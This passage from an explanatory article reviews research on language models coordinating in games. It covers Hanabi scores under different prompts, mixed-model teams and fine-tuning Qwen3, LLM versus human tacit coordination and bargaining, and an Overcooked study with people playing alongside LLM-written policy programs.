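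The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the state of the game, including what hints had directly revealed. The second also listed every colour and rank each card could still be, added advice on strategy, and asked the model to calculate probabilities. The third left out those deductions, so each model had to work them out and keep its own notes from turn to turn, as a person would. They tried the third prompt on only four of the strongest models.

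Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored more than 13 points, and the others scored less than 10. The best averaged 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The second prompt helped most reasoning models but lowered scores for all but one of the others. When models had to keep their own notes, scores fell by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3 and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Much of the shortfall thus comes from losing track of the game and would remain even if the players agreed on every convention.

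Mixing models did not cause the collapse seen with self-play agents. With the third prompt, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini gave scores in between, with a gain of about 1.7 points in teams of five. The result covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that neither relied on conventions the other could not interpret.

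The models may have avoided a clash by using few conventions. Fukushima and colleagues paired five language-model set-ups with a version of Full, the program that treats hints as instructions. Literal information made success certain in 96% of GPT-5.4's plays and in 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's plays when it used step-by-step reasoning. Without that reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini took more risks, and its 56 uncertain plays failed 77% of the time, about as often as a calculation from literal information predicted.

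The models' own hints conveyed more than their literal content. Full's plays failed between 12 and 38 percentage points less often than predicted, probably because the models tended to hint at playable cards. However, the models rarely took similar risks on the hints they received. The software stopped most of these games after 30 rounds, so the results mainly cover early and middle play.

Applying a human convention can cause a mismatch when the partner isn't following it. In Hayler and colleagues' small version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and one life, a common failure was that the model receiving a hint interpreted it using the "Good Touch Principle", a human convention of hinting only at cards the recipient should eventually play, when its partner wasn't following that principle. Text agents scored well below agents trained with a high entropy bonus, which reached 7.7 out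 of 9.

Ramesh and colleagues improved a small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, by training it on Hanabi. Training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%, and it learned to hint at 1s early and play them, which it had rarely done before. Training it instead by reinforcement learning, with another language model's ratings of possible moves, raised its average score by 7.5 points to about 12.3 with the second prompt, and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with the third. These scores come from teams of copies, so they do not show whether other partners would understand the trained model better. Reinforcement learning on Hanabi also raised the success of ten copies in a different group guessing game from about 61% to 72%.

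### What models and people find obvious

All the play described so far was between programs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Those experiments had 28 multiple-choice questions and about 50 participants. Under some instructions participants just picked an answer, and under others they tried to match a partner's.

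The main analysis covered seven openly available models. When asked just to pick an option, they agreed with one another more than people did. When the aim was to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often chose options that stood out for cultural reasons, while the models favoured options that stood out structurally, especially the central one. More reasoning did not help here either. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

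Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement with each other to the human level or above. But agreement within each group does not show that the two groups agree. Suppose the only options are X and Y, and 80% of people choose X while 80% of models choose Y. Two people match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, as do two models, but a person and a model match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

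Aharon and colleagues also matched two OpenAI models with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Each player says who should get each disk on a board, and both lose points when they disagree. People's choices earned an average of 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one. Asking the smaller model to choose what people would find most salient raised the human average to 26.4 but lowered the model's from 28.5 to 24.3. The two players' interests partly conflict in this game, and people could not adapt to the models because their choices were recorded beforehand.

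### A test with people in Overcooked

In one Overcooked experiment, people played live with agents built by a language model. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*) had a model write a program before play and revise it after practice games. One part of the program predicts what the partner will do, and the other uses that prediction to choose a task. Ordinary software handled the walking. The finished program ran without calling the model, which made it much faster than agents that call a model during play.

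Volunteers played with the full program and two simpler versions in the five original kitchens. The full program had the highest average score in every kitchen, followed by the version that predicted the partner but did not use the prediction when choosing a task. The version with no prediction came last. Most of the differences between the full program and the simpler versions were statistically significant.

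With AI partners, by contrast, the version that ignored its own predictions did best in Coordination Ring, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. Choosing a version based only on results with AI partners would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for people in three of the five kitchens. The researchers suggest that acting on a prediction is less reliable when the partner's behaviour is hard to interpret.

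The experiment supports using predictions of what a person will do next, such as fetching a dish when the soup is ready. It does not show that the program had learned human conventions, since a cook could predict that step from the state of the kitchen. The volunteers played only with versions of the same method, so the experiment does not show whether a language model is a better partner for people than an agent trained with a varied population or one trained to imitate human play.
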